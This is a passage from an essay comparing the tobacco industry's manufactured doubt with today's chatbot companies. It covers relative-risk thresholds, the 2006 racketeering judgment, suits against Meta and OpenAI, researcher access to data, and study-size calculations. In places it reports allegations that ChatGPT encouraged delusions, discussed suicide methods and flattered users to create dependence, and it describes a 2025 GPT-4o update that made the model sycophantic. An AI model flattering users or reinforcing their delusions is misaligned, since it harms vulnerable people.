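The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was preparing an assessment of these risks. According to Landman and Glantz (2009), political and administrative tactics that Philip Morris called "sand in the gears" delayed it by two and a half years, until December 1992. According to UCSF (2001), the university that keeps an archive of the industry's documents, Philip Morris also hired public relations firms to help set up the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which was meant to look like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers.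 In Europe the company promoted a set of standards called "Good Epidemiology Practices," which chemical manufacturers had first proposed.

This campaign included a call to reject any study with a relative risk of 2 or less. A fairly ordinary confounder can produce a relative risk of 1.2 or 1.3, which is a reason to test weak links carefully but not to reject them automatically. If the Surgeon General had applied a cutoff of 2 to studies of smokers themselves, he would have had to discard the evidence on coronary heart disease, which accounted for the most extra deaths in Hammond and Horn's study.

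Chatbot companies would find a cutoff of 2 convenient too, since the link between daily AI use and depression is well below it.

### Who pays for the research

The European Environment Agency points out that sponsoring, publishing and criticizing research is expensive, so companies can do more of it than public health groups. The results tend to suit the companies. The reference work *Tobacco in Australia* cites a 2017 review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-linked authors, 76% reached conclusions favorable to the industry, and none reached unfavorable ones. Several medical journals, including the *BMJ*, now refuse research funded by the tobacco industry.

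Company funding doesn't make a result false, though, and the industry's critics can have competing interests too. The epidemiologist James Enstrom published a study that found little harm from second-hand smoke, and critics attacked him for taking tobacco money. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he complains that one of them, Jonathan Samet, did not disclose as a competing interest that he had testified against the industry in a 1998 trial. Enstrom is right that readers should know about both the funding and the testimony. But the evidence of harm didn't depend on Samet, because many teams with no stake in any lawsuit had also linked second-hand smoke to disease.

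Chatbot research has a similar problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI helped run the four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab, and only OpenAI could have supplied the 3 million conversations for the related study of emotional use. Both projects still reported results unfavorable to the company, including that people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent. Two studies are too few to compare with the toxicology papers, and we don't know what else OpenAI has studied.

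### The racketeering judgment of 2006

The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written for organized crime. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. On August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers. She found that they had:

- falsely denied that smoking damages health
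- falsely denied that smoking and nicotine are addictive
- falsely denied that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction
- falsely presented light and low-tar cigarettes as less risky
- falsely denied that they marketed to young people
- falsely denied that second-hand smoke causes disease
- suppressed documents and research to keep the public from learning the truth and to limit their liability in court

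According to the D.C. Circuit, the evidence suggested that the companies had understood for some time, better than regulators did, how smokers of light cigarettes compensated for the weaker smoke. The companies kept selling these brands to people who were worried about their health.

Kessler wrote that the companies had sold "their lethal product with zeal, with deception," as quoted in The Honolulu Advertiser. But the government failed to show that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. Kessler treated Liggett differently from the other companies because it had admitted that smoking causes cancer and had cooperated with the government. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Philip Morris and its parent company called the ruling "not supported by the law or the evidence." The appeals court upheld most of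 the ruling in 2009.

The penalties were mild. The government had asked for $280 billion of the companies' past profits, but the appeals court ruled during the trial that the racketeering law did not allow this. Kessler ordered the companies to stop using words like "light" and to publish corrections. According to *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*, a timeline by the anti-smoking group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the corrections reached the companies' websites and cigarette packs in 2018 and shops in 2023, seventeen years after the judgment.

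The judgment probably also rests on an incomplete record. Philip Morris received a $2.75 million sanction in 2004 after eleven of its most senior people violated an order to preserve documents, according to the Justice Department.

### Telling honest doubt from manufactured doubt

A company that says "this has not been proved" may be right, and good scientists often say the same thing. We can't tell a company's doubt from a scientist's by the wording alone, but three checks are useful.

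One test is whether people who dispute the evidence say the same thing in private. From at least the early 1960s, the cigarette makers said something very different in private, but as far as anyone knows, Fisher did not. Outsiders can usually check this only after a leak or a lawsuit.

Another question is whether the company publishes results it doesn't like. Rodgman wrote in 1962 that much of Reynolds's data remained unpublished because it concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer, or material the company might patent. A company can also avoid unwelcome results by never running the study, which is harder to detect.

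We can also look at what evidence the company asks for, and whether it asks for more after getting that evidence. Little's demands are a clear example. But people sometimes raise their standards in good faith after learning about a new source of error, as epidemiologists did after the hormone therapy trial. A company would be more believable if it said in advance which study would change its mind, and then accepted the result.

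These checks cannot establish whether the product is harmful, because a company could be dishonest about a safe product or honestly unaware that its product is harming people.

### What an injured person has to prove

In a civil case, the standard of proof is usually "more likely than not," or a probability above 50%. Someone who sues over an injury has to prove both that the product can cause this kind of harm (general causation) and that it caused their own injury (specific causation).

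Lawyers often connect the two with a simple calculation. If an exposure has a relative risk of RR, then the excess share of cases among exposed people is:

share of exposed cases due to the exposure = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

This reaches 50% when the relative risk is 2. So if all we know about a patient is that they were exposed and fell ill, a relative risk above 2 means the exposure more likely than not caused the illness.

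| Link | Relative risk | Share of exposed people's cases due to the exposure, if the link is causal |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 10 | 90% |
| A doubled risk | 2 | 50% |
| Using AI several times a day and elevated psychosis risk, in Buck and Maheux's survey | 1.8 | 44% |
| Second-hand smoke and heart disease | 1.3 | 23% |
| Daily AI use and depression, in Perlis and colleagues' survey | 1.2 | 17% |

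In its campaign, the cigarette industry took the relative risk threshold of 2 from this kind of reasoning about individual cases and applied it to the question of whether second-hand smoke causes disease across a population. A relative risk of 1.3 may be too low to show that second-hand smoke gave a particular waiter heart disease, but it can still mean that second-hand smoke gives thousands of waiters heart disease each year.

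The calculation also has problems in individual cases, because we usually know more about a patient than that they were exposed. The Danish man who became manic after giving ChatGPT his diary had no family history and took no drugs, so he would have a stronger case than the relative risk alone suggests. The man who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine would have a weaker case than it suggests. The formula also misses harm when exposure brings forward an illness that would have happened anyway. Suppose heavy chatbot use made people depressed at 35 who would otherwise have become depressed at 40. A study that counted everyone who had been depressed by age 60 would find a relative risk of 1, although each of these people had lost five years free of depression.

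Courts disagree about how strictly to require proof that an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether the morning sickness drug Bendectin had caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. Judges can ask, for example, whether other scientists have tested and reviewed the method and how often it gives wrong answers. When the case went back to a lower court, the judges rejected the families' experts, partly because the experts had not shown that the drug more than doubled the risk. Other courts accept a smaller increase in risk if there is good evidence about the individual plaintiff.

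An expert testifying today that chatbots cause psychosis would have to rely mainly on case reports, conversation logs and tests with simulated users. A judge could reasonably exclude an opinion based on those alone. The expert could more easily support the narrower claim that a chatbot worsened one patient's existing delusions, because the jury could read the conversation. Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts, which have their own rules on experts, but judges there also exclude speculative testimony.

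Smokers who sued had to prove both that smoking causes disease and that it had caused their own. HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* describes *Engle*, a Florida class action in which a jury decided in 1999 that cigarettes were addictive and caused 20 diseases. The state's supreme court later broke up the class and threw out $145 billion in punitive damages, but it let former members rely on those findings in their own suits. They no longer had to prove that smoking causes lung cancer, but they still had to prove that their own case qualified. The companies won 34 of the first 105 of these trials.

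In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes the companies' new defense, which was that "everyone knew but no one had proof," so anyone who took up smoking had only themselves to blame. But in January 1954, the month of the Frank Statement, only 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer.

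### How the states got around the problem

In the 1990s, state governments sued tobacco companies to recover what the states had spent treating diseases caused by smoking. If smoking causes 86% of lung cancers, a state can claim 86% of the cost of treating them without identifying which patients' cancers were caused by smoking. The companies also couldn't argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke, because the plaintiff was the state.

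The companies settled, so no jury decided whether this would have worked nationally. Four states settled separately, and 46 joined the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998. The companies agreed to pay about $246 billion in total. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the industry's center for research on indoor air.

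States can also sue under consumer-protection laws, which forbid companies from misleading their customers. The state has to prove that the company made a deceptive claim, and can often collect a penalty for each violation.

| Kind of case | Must someone prove that the product can cause the harm? | Must someone prove that it harmed a particular person? |
|---|---|---|
| Injury suit, such as those by the Florida smokers | Yes | Yes |
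| State suit to recover medical costs | Yes | No, a statistical share may be enough |
| Consumer-protection suit | Only if the disputed claim depends on it | Usually not |
| Racketeering suit over false health claims | Yes, to show that the denials were false | No |

The third row matters most for chatbots. If a company says its chatbot is safe for teenagers, a state may need evidence of harm to show that this is false. But if the company says it tests every model thoroughly and it doesn't, the state can win without proving that anyone became ill. Such a win would be evidence about the company's honesty, but would add almost nothing to what we know about whether chatbots cause depression.

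### Meta's verdicts and settlement

Social media companies have already faced both kinds of case. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million after finding that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, which in California means that it contributed to the harm but need not have been the only cause. Meta blamed difficulties in her life outside social media, and both companies said they would appeal. The same week, in a case that did not depend on a diagnosis of any one child, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer-protection law for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children.

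On August 26, 2026, during another trial, Meta settled with most of the states over claims that it had designed addictive products for children. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that the settlement includes 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. According to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), the agreement will change how young people use Instagram and Facebook. Meta (2026) said the settlement continued its efforts to support teenagers, such as the special accounts it introduced for them in 2024, and called on TikTok and YouTube to take the same measures. The settlement includes no court finding that Instagram causes depression or any other harm.

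The comparison with tobacco comes up mostly because of Meta's internal research. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked documents that included a slide in which Meta's researchers reported that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied, fairly, that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on most other subjects more of the struggling girls said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Another weakness of the survey is that it asked girls to judge Instagram's effect on them, which people aren't very good at, as the Replika trial showed.

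A second, more serious dispute concerns Meta's experiment Project Mercury. According to court filings that became public in November 2025, Meta began the experiment in 2020, and people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing Meta allege that it buried the result. Meta says it stopped the project because the method was flawed. The method may have been flawed, since the participants knew they had given up Facebook, but the same was true of Allcott's experiment, which was still worth publishing. Meta could have released its results along with its doubts about them.

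Meta did cooperate with the outside researchers who ran the much larger Facebook and Instagram experiment before the 2020 election, and the researchers published their finding that people felt slightly better after leaving the platforms. Meta's record on publishing unwelcome results is therefore mixed, unlike the cigarette companies' record as it stood after a nine-month trial.

### The suits against OpenAI

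Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. They also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to keep people engaged and make them dependent. Other complaints, such as those about poor tax advice and the collection of children's data, have little to do with psychological harm.

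These states share the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, so their eight suits should count as one set of allegations.

Texas followed with a suit on October 23 that also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes two counts, one under the state's deceptive trade practices law and one under a law to protect children online. Texas wants the court to ban ChatGPT for minors in the state, impose penalties of $10,000 per violation and require independent safety reviews, according to *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (WBAP, 2026). Attorney General Ken Paxton, who filed the suit, is running for the US Senate with heavy support from Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*,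 2026). Paxton may therefore have a motive besides public health, but his claims could still be true.

Private plaintiffs have sued as well. The group Tech Justice Law and its partners had already filed a dozen cases in California's state courts and added four more on October 14. Many of these are now part of a coordinated proceeding, where one judge handles shared questions such as which documents OpenAI must hand over. Each plaintiff will still have to prove that ChatGPT harmed them or their relative, which will be much harder than what the states have to prove.

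No court has ruled on whether any of these allegations are true. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It responded more specifically to a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI answered that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

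Both accounts could be accurate, since Moore and colleagues found both kinds of reply in real conversations. A jury would still have to decide whether he would have lived without the harmful replies.

### How well the tobacco comparison fits

OpenAI has so far been more open than the cigarette companies were. It published estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis, suicidal planning or emotional attachment, although it must have known the numbers would make bad headlines. In August 2025 it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Independent tests later found the same weakness in several models. OpenAI has added parental controls, and it reported that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

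There are good reasons to be skeptical of such measures. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements on marketing didn't work. The companies promoted the agreements anyway to avoid regulation and gain access to governments. Their programs to prevent youth smoking either had no effect or increased it. OpenAI's figure of 65% to 80% comes from the company's own assessment of ChatGPT's replies and doesn't measure whether users are any healthier.

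One alternative is to judge companies by results. HHS describes a failed 1998 tobacco bill that would have fined the industry up to $2 billion a year unless youth smoking fell by 30% in five years and 60% in ten. To do the same with chatbots, regulators would need a trustworthy measure of dependence or loneliness, which they currently lack.

The allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people dependent resembles Kessler's finding about nicotine, but that finding was based on the companies' extensive research into how nicotine works and how a cigarette's design changes the dose. Sycophancy can arise without any plan to make users dependent. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days. By the company's account, some of its testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but it went ahead because users who tried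 the update liked it. That was poor judgment, and it shows how commercial pressure could make a chatbot worse for people, but it is not evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended to make users dependent or knew that they would become ill.

The largest difference is in the strength of the evidence. When Teague reviewed the literature for Reynolds in 1953, he found enough to conclude that heavy smoking was probably dangerous. A researcher at OpenAI who did the same today would find mostly evidence that deserves the grade "inadequate." If the company says that nobody has shown that chatbots cause depression, it is agreeing with Bengio and colleagues. We could fairly call this manufactured doubt if OpenAI were withholding stronger results, or if it dismissed good studies when they came out.

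We don't know whether it has such results. The first research based on the tobacco industry's internal documents appeared in 1995, more than forty years after the Frank Statement, so the absence of damning documents about chatbots in 2026 isn't very reassuring, though it isn't evidence of a cover-up either. For now, I worry more about studies that nobody runs than about hidden proof. OpenAI could follow far more users for far longer than any university can, but the TIRC's history shows that a company can fund plenty of research without studying whether its product causes harm.

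## The data that studies of chatbots would need

Doll and Hill measured exposure with a short questionnaire about smoking, and the outcome with death certificates. Cigarette companies held neither record, so they could not withhold them. The best record of chatbot exposure is on the chatbot companies' own servers. OpenAI may have every word a man typed to ChatGPT, but not the diagnosis of depression he received a month later, and his doctor may never have asked about ChatGPT. A good study has to link each person's chat logs to their medical records.

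### What to record

Hours of use is the simplest measure of exposure, but it is nearly as crude as asking whether someone has ever smoked. Almost every man in the hospital study had smoked, whether or not he had lung cancer, so Doll and Hill learned much more by asking how much the men smoked.

Studies would need to record what people use chatbots for, as well as for how many hours. A study that recorded only hours would put a programmer who debugs code with a chatbot for three hours a day in the same group as a widower who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a night. Suppose that 80 of 100 such users use chatbots for work and have the usual 10% risk of depression, while the other 20 use them for company, which raises their risk to 20%. Twelve of the 100 would be depressed instead of the usual ten, a relative risk of only 1.2, and the researchers couldn't tell which users were in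 danger.

At a minimum, a study would need to know the following about each participant:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Minutes and messages per day | A steady habit may have different effects from a few all-night sessions |
| Time of day | Late use may cost people sleep, and sleeplessness may also lead to late use |
| Purpose of each conversation | Perlis and colleagues linked personal use to depression, but not use for work or school |
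| Model and version | In Nicholls and colleagues' test, a long conversation made GPT-4o's replies riskier and GPT-5.2's safer |
| Memory and persona settings | People may grow more attached to a chatbot that remembers them or plays a partner |
| Safety interventions, such as crisis-line messages and break reminders | They change what the user experiences, and show when the company's software detected distress |
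| A validated questionnaire, before and after | Without the earlier score, nobody can tell whether the loneliness or the chatbot came first |

Studies would need dates and version names because companies often change their chatbots. The update that made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering lasted only days in April 2025. Hardly anyone who used ChatGPT that spring could say from memory whether they had talked to that version, but researchers could tell from a dated log.

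A validated questionnaire is one whose scores researchers have checked against a better measure, usually clinical interviews. Good ones exist for depression but not for emotional dependence on a chatbot, so researchers would first have to validate one.

No single company could supply all the data. Someone may use ChatGPT at work, Replika at night and Gemini on their phone, so a study based on OpenAI's logs alone would be like a smoking study that counted only Marlboros. Researchers would also have to ask about sleep, drugs and earlier illness, and recruit people who barely use chatbots.

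A company could export the minutes, times, versions, settings and interventions without anyone reading the conversations. Researchers would need the text only to determine the purpose of use and to study the chatbot's replies.

### Studies run with the companies

OpenAI could assemble most of the exposure data for hundreds of millions of people, but so far it has shared a little of it, through joint research with the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of chatbots.

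More data of the same kind would not fill the gaps in OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. The study covered only English conversations with people in the United States and left out anyone who reported being under 18. It defined "heavy" users as the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on a given day, so someone who only typed to ChatGPT would not have counted as one, however much they used it.

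The company also decides which questions to allow. Representatives of some platforms have proposed that researchers submit hypotheses for the company to test. This protects users' privacy, but it rules out unexpected discoveries. Hammond and Horn would have missed most of the harm from smoking if they had been allowed to ask only about lung cancer.

Companies can also end voluntary access. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, and X began to charge high fees for its data (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*). In Britain, an expert taskforce spent a year on access to social media data and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

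The records of a company's own experiments may be the most valuable data it could share. Technology companies routinely test a change by giving it to a random share of users. If OpenAI gave a more talkative version of its chatbot to a million randomly chosen users, and asked a sample of them and of its other users about loneliness before and after, the trial would be far larger than any a university has run. Researchers have asked social media platforms for records of such tests, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) report on a talk by the data scientist Katrin Weller.

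### Logs that users donate

Users can give researchers their own chat logs without going through the company. ChatGPT lets people download their conversation history, with the text and time of each message, and EU law entitles people to a copy of the personal data any company holds about them. Users can also donate histories from several chatbots, which no company can do. But the download doesn't include chats the user has deleted, which may well be the most embarrassing or alarming ones.

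The larger problem is who donates their logs. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a Canadian group that supplied logs for Moore and colleagues' research, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals from 31 countries. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, estimates that only about 5% of these conversations began with someone seeking therapy. We can't tell whether that figure is reassuring about people who use chatbots as therapists without knowing how common such use is. If only 2% of all users started out seeking therapy, they would be overrepresented among the spirals.

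Asking an ordinary group of users for their chat logs works better, but most may refuse. Only about a fifth of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed donated theirs. The logs and the full survey gave different results, perhaps because the donors were unusual or because logs measure use better than people's own estimates do.

A project at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford would compare the chat logs of patients with mental illness with records of their psychiatric history and treatment. López González describes the plan, which was due to start in 2026, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist on the project, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania and don't cause it, and heavy chatbot use could also be a symptom.

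Researchers can use dated chat logs and clinical notes to see whether a patient's heavy chatbot use began before or after the first symptoms. That would be a big improvement on existing case reports, which often depend on what patients and relatives remember. But a study of patients alone will still lack a comparison group of similar people who stayed well.

Sarma also hopes to find patterns in the logs that predict a crisis, so that companies could restrict access or alert a child's parents. A pattern could predict a crisis without causing it, as the showers might. But psychosis is so rare that, in the general population, most warnings would be wrong even if the system were very accurate. At 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year, a system that caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 22 people who were becoming psychotic and 1,000 who weren't.

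Researchers who collect logs as people write them may read that a participant is planning suicide. They would then have to act, which could change the outcome they set out to measure. They can avoid this by collecting old logs, but then they can't ask participants how they felt before they started using the chatbot.

### Health records

The Nordic countries have the best records of health outcomes. In Denmark, every resident has an identification number that appears in hospital, prescription and death records, and approved researchers can link these records on secure servers. A Danish team could ask 20,000 people for permission to combine their chat exports with their medical records. The team could then keep tracking diagnoses even if participants stopped answering surveys, as many participants in Folk and Dunn's study did.

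But registers miss people who never seek treatment, and they contain no diagnosis of loneliness. Chatbots could also change how many people are diagnosed with depression without changing how anyone feels. Diagnoses would fall if people confided in ChatGPT instead of seeing a doctor, and rise if ChatGPT often urged unhappy users to see one. A study would therefore need questionnaires as well as diagnoses.

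People who agree to share both their chats and their medical records will also differ from other users. For example, someone in the middle of a paranoid episode is unlikely to consent.

Clinics could improve the data more cheaply by asking every new patient the same few questions about chatbots. Shaddy Saba, a social work researcher at New York University, told Mills Rodrigo that clinicians who don't ask are "flying blind." If clinics asked everyone, the records would also include harmless use, which the doctors in Aarhus probably wrote down less often.

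### Legal access in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give vetted researchers access to internal data for studying "systemic risks." The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* lists effects on minors and on users' mental well-being among these risks, so a study of chatbots and depression should qualify. Companion apps with fewer users are exempt, even if each user spends many hours on them.

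The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The company has four months to comply, so its duty to share data with vetted researchers begins only around the start of 2027.

Even then, researchers may not get the conversations they most need, such as those in which a user confides in ChatGPT about a divorce, because the user isn't searching the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service," and OpenAI did not contest that description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million are users of its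 search function, and that the status of ordinary chat is unsettled. They think there is a case for treating chat as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. That seems sensible, since the same model answers in both search and chat, but the Commission or a court may have to decide.

The procedure is also slow and demanding. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened, and were rejected on February 19, 2026. Their application failed on five of seven points. For example, they had not adequately justified their request for the data, and they had not proved that they were university researchers, because they submitted documents in the wrong language. They mostly blame themselves, and they advise others to treat an application as a legal case that needs their university's lawyers and security staff.

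Other researchers have not done much better. They had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 without anyone getting access, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026), and Bruns wrote in mid-September that regulators had still approved none. But Vermeulen and Lemoine had written two weeks earlier that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google, which is hard to reconcile with Bruns's account. The Irish regulator will decide on requests for ChatGPT data. Researchers must also apply separately for each company's data, which is inconvenient when they are studying people who use several chatbots.

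An approved request would still not give researchers medical records, because OpenAI has none. Researchers would need participants' consent to link chat logs to medical records, and those participants could often provide the logs themselves. Article 40 would be most useful for data that users can't download, such as records of safety interventions and the company's own experiments.

### American reports, inquiries and lawsuits

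The United States has no equivalent right, but several states require companies to report some numbers. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. Starting July 1, 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and contain no personal information about users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Oregon's law also requires annual reports to the state health authority, according to JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546*. That law and a similar one in Washington take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

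The counts will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 2 million referrals one year and 3 million the next, its users may have become more distressed, its detection system more sensitive or its app more popular. One person could also account for fifty referrals. The reports would be much more useful if they included the number of users, the number who received at least one referral, and the date of any change to the detection system. Comparing states may not work either, because the three laws differ meaningfully in scope and requirements, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026).

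Federal regulators can demand much more. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from keeping users engaged. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and could obtain internal studies that outsiders don't know exist. But it must keep trade secrets confidential, and after it began a similar inquiry into social media in December 2020, it took almost four years to publish its report.

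Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal research and users' conversations. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this invaded its users' privacy. The court restricts the sample's use to the case, so psychiatrists can't search it for delusions. Suits over psychological harm will produce more relevant logs, but only from people who sued. The tobacco documents became useful to scientists mainly because settlements and court orders put them in public archives, so a settlement with a chatbot company could be valuable to researchers if it required the same.

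### Privacy and the companies' objections

Companies say that they limit access to data to protect their users, and for chatbots this is a serious argument. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and they also tell it about other people. A woman who donates her logs may disclose her sister's miscarriage and her boss's drinking, though neither of them agreed to it. Removing names helps, but many people could still identify the sister if the logs mention that she is the only vet on a small island.

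When the EU was drawing up its rules, social media platforms also argued that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly. In the 2010s, for example, an academic collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Researchers reply that the platforms sell much of the same data, as Bruns reports. Article 40 now requires researchers to show that they can keep data secure.

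The point about selling data is weaker against OpenAI, which says it doesn't sell conversations to advertisers. But Olaizola Rosenblat writes that since August 2026 the company has shown Europeans advertisements that match the topic of their conversation. If OpenAI's software can recognize a conversation about running to advertise shoes, it can probably count conversations about loneliness without showing anyone the text. OpenAI has another reason for caution, since the people suing it could use a study's findings.

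A secure analysis environment meets many of these objections. Researchers log in to a protected computer, analyze the data there and take away only results that staff have checked. Under the EU's rules, the national regulator sets the legal, organizational and technical conditions of access. Researchers can read individual conversations if their permission allows it, but other scientists can't easily check their work. Goanta and Iamnitchi worry that peer review will suffer because contracts will forbid researchers to share the data with anyone outside their team. Staff also usually delete very small counts, which could identify someone, so a table of psychosis cases by age, sex and model version might end up mostly blank.

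Automated summaries protect privacy better, because nobody reads the conversations. In the joint study with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI's classifiers returned only labels and kept no text. Anthropic's system Clio has an AI model summarize conversations and group similar ones, and it discards groups with too few users. This safeguard is sensible, but it could discard a rare and dangerous kind of conversation.

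Classifiers make mistakes too, and even a small error rate can hide a real effect. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 users rely on a chatbot for company and that this doubles their risk of depression from 10% to 20%. A classifier finds 80 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 users, or 99 people:

- depressed among the 179 flagged users = 80 × 0.2 + 99 × 0.1 ≈ 26, or 14.5%
- depressed among the 9,821 others = 20 × 0.2 + 9,801 × 0.1 ≈ 984, or 10.0%

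The relative risk would appear to be about 1.4 instead of 2. Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the classifier is wrong, which someone has to measure by reading a sample of conversations. A few thousand users could agree to let clinicians read theirs, and the company could then run the classifier on everyone else's conversations without showing them to anybody.

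## Which studies would settle the question, and how long they would take

Good data won't help much if a study includes too few people. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should choose the smallest effect they want to be able to find and work out how many people they need to find it. The calculations below use the common conventions of 80% *power* and a 5% *significance level*. Power of 80% means that the study has an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the true effect is exactly the chosen size. A significance level of 5% means that it has a 5% chance of getting such a result if there is no effect. In the formulas, the power appears as 0.84 and the significance level as 1.96, both of which come from the bell curve.

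### Finding an effect

When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI for two weeks, loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations. To find out whether an effect that small lasts for a year, researchers could help half of a group of regular users to cut down and leave the others alone. They would need:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

Because the formula squares the effect, an effect half as large takes four times as many people. This matters in a year-long trial because many people won't do what the researchers ask. If only half of the first group cut down, the average effect drops to 0.05 and the trial needs about 6,280 people per group. Dropouts also raise the total. If a quarter of participants leave, researchers have to recruit about 2,090 per group to end up with 1,570.

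Measuring loneliness at the start reduces the number of people the trial needs. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs 1 − 0.7² = 51% as many people, or about 800 per group. This is presumably how Zhao and colleagues got a significant result from only 625 people. The reduction would be smaller over a year, because people's scores drift.

Psychosis is too rare for a trial, so the quickest design is a case-control study. Assume that 10% of healthy controls are heavy chatbot users and that heavy use doubles the odds of psychosis. The controls' odds of being heavy users are 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.111, so the patients' odds are 0.222, which means that 18.18% of patients are heavy users. The average of 10% and 18.18% is 14.09%. To tell the two groups apart, the study needs:

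people per group = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.1409 × 0.8591) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1818 × 0.8182)]² ÷ (0.1818 − 0.1)² ≈ 283

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Heavy users among controls | True odds ratio | Patients needed, with as many controls |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 283 |
| 5% | 2 | 516 |
| 2% | 2 | about 1,220 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 911 |

Finding 283 patients is realistic. At 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year, a region with a million working-age adults would have about 250 first episodes a year. If 60% of those patients shared their chat logs, recruitment would take about two years. If only a fifth did, as in Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, it would take almost six years unless the researchers recruited from clinics in several regions.

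A cohort study would have to be much larger, since nearly everyone in it stays well. Its power depends on how many people become ill, not on how many sign up. To detect a doubled risk, researchers need this many cases:

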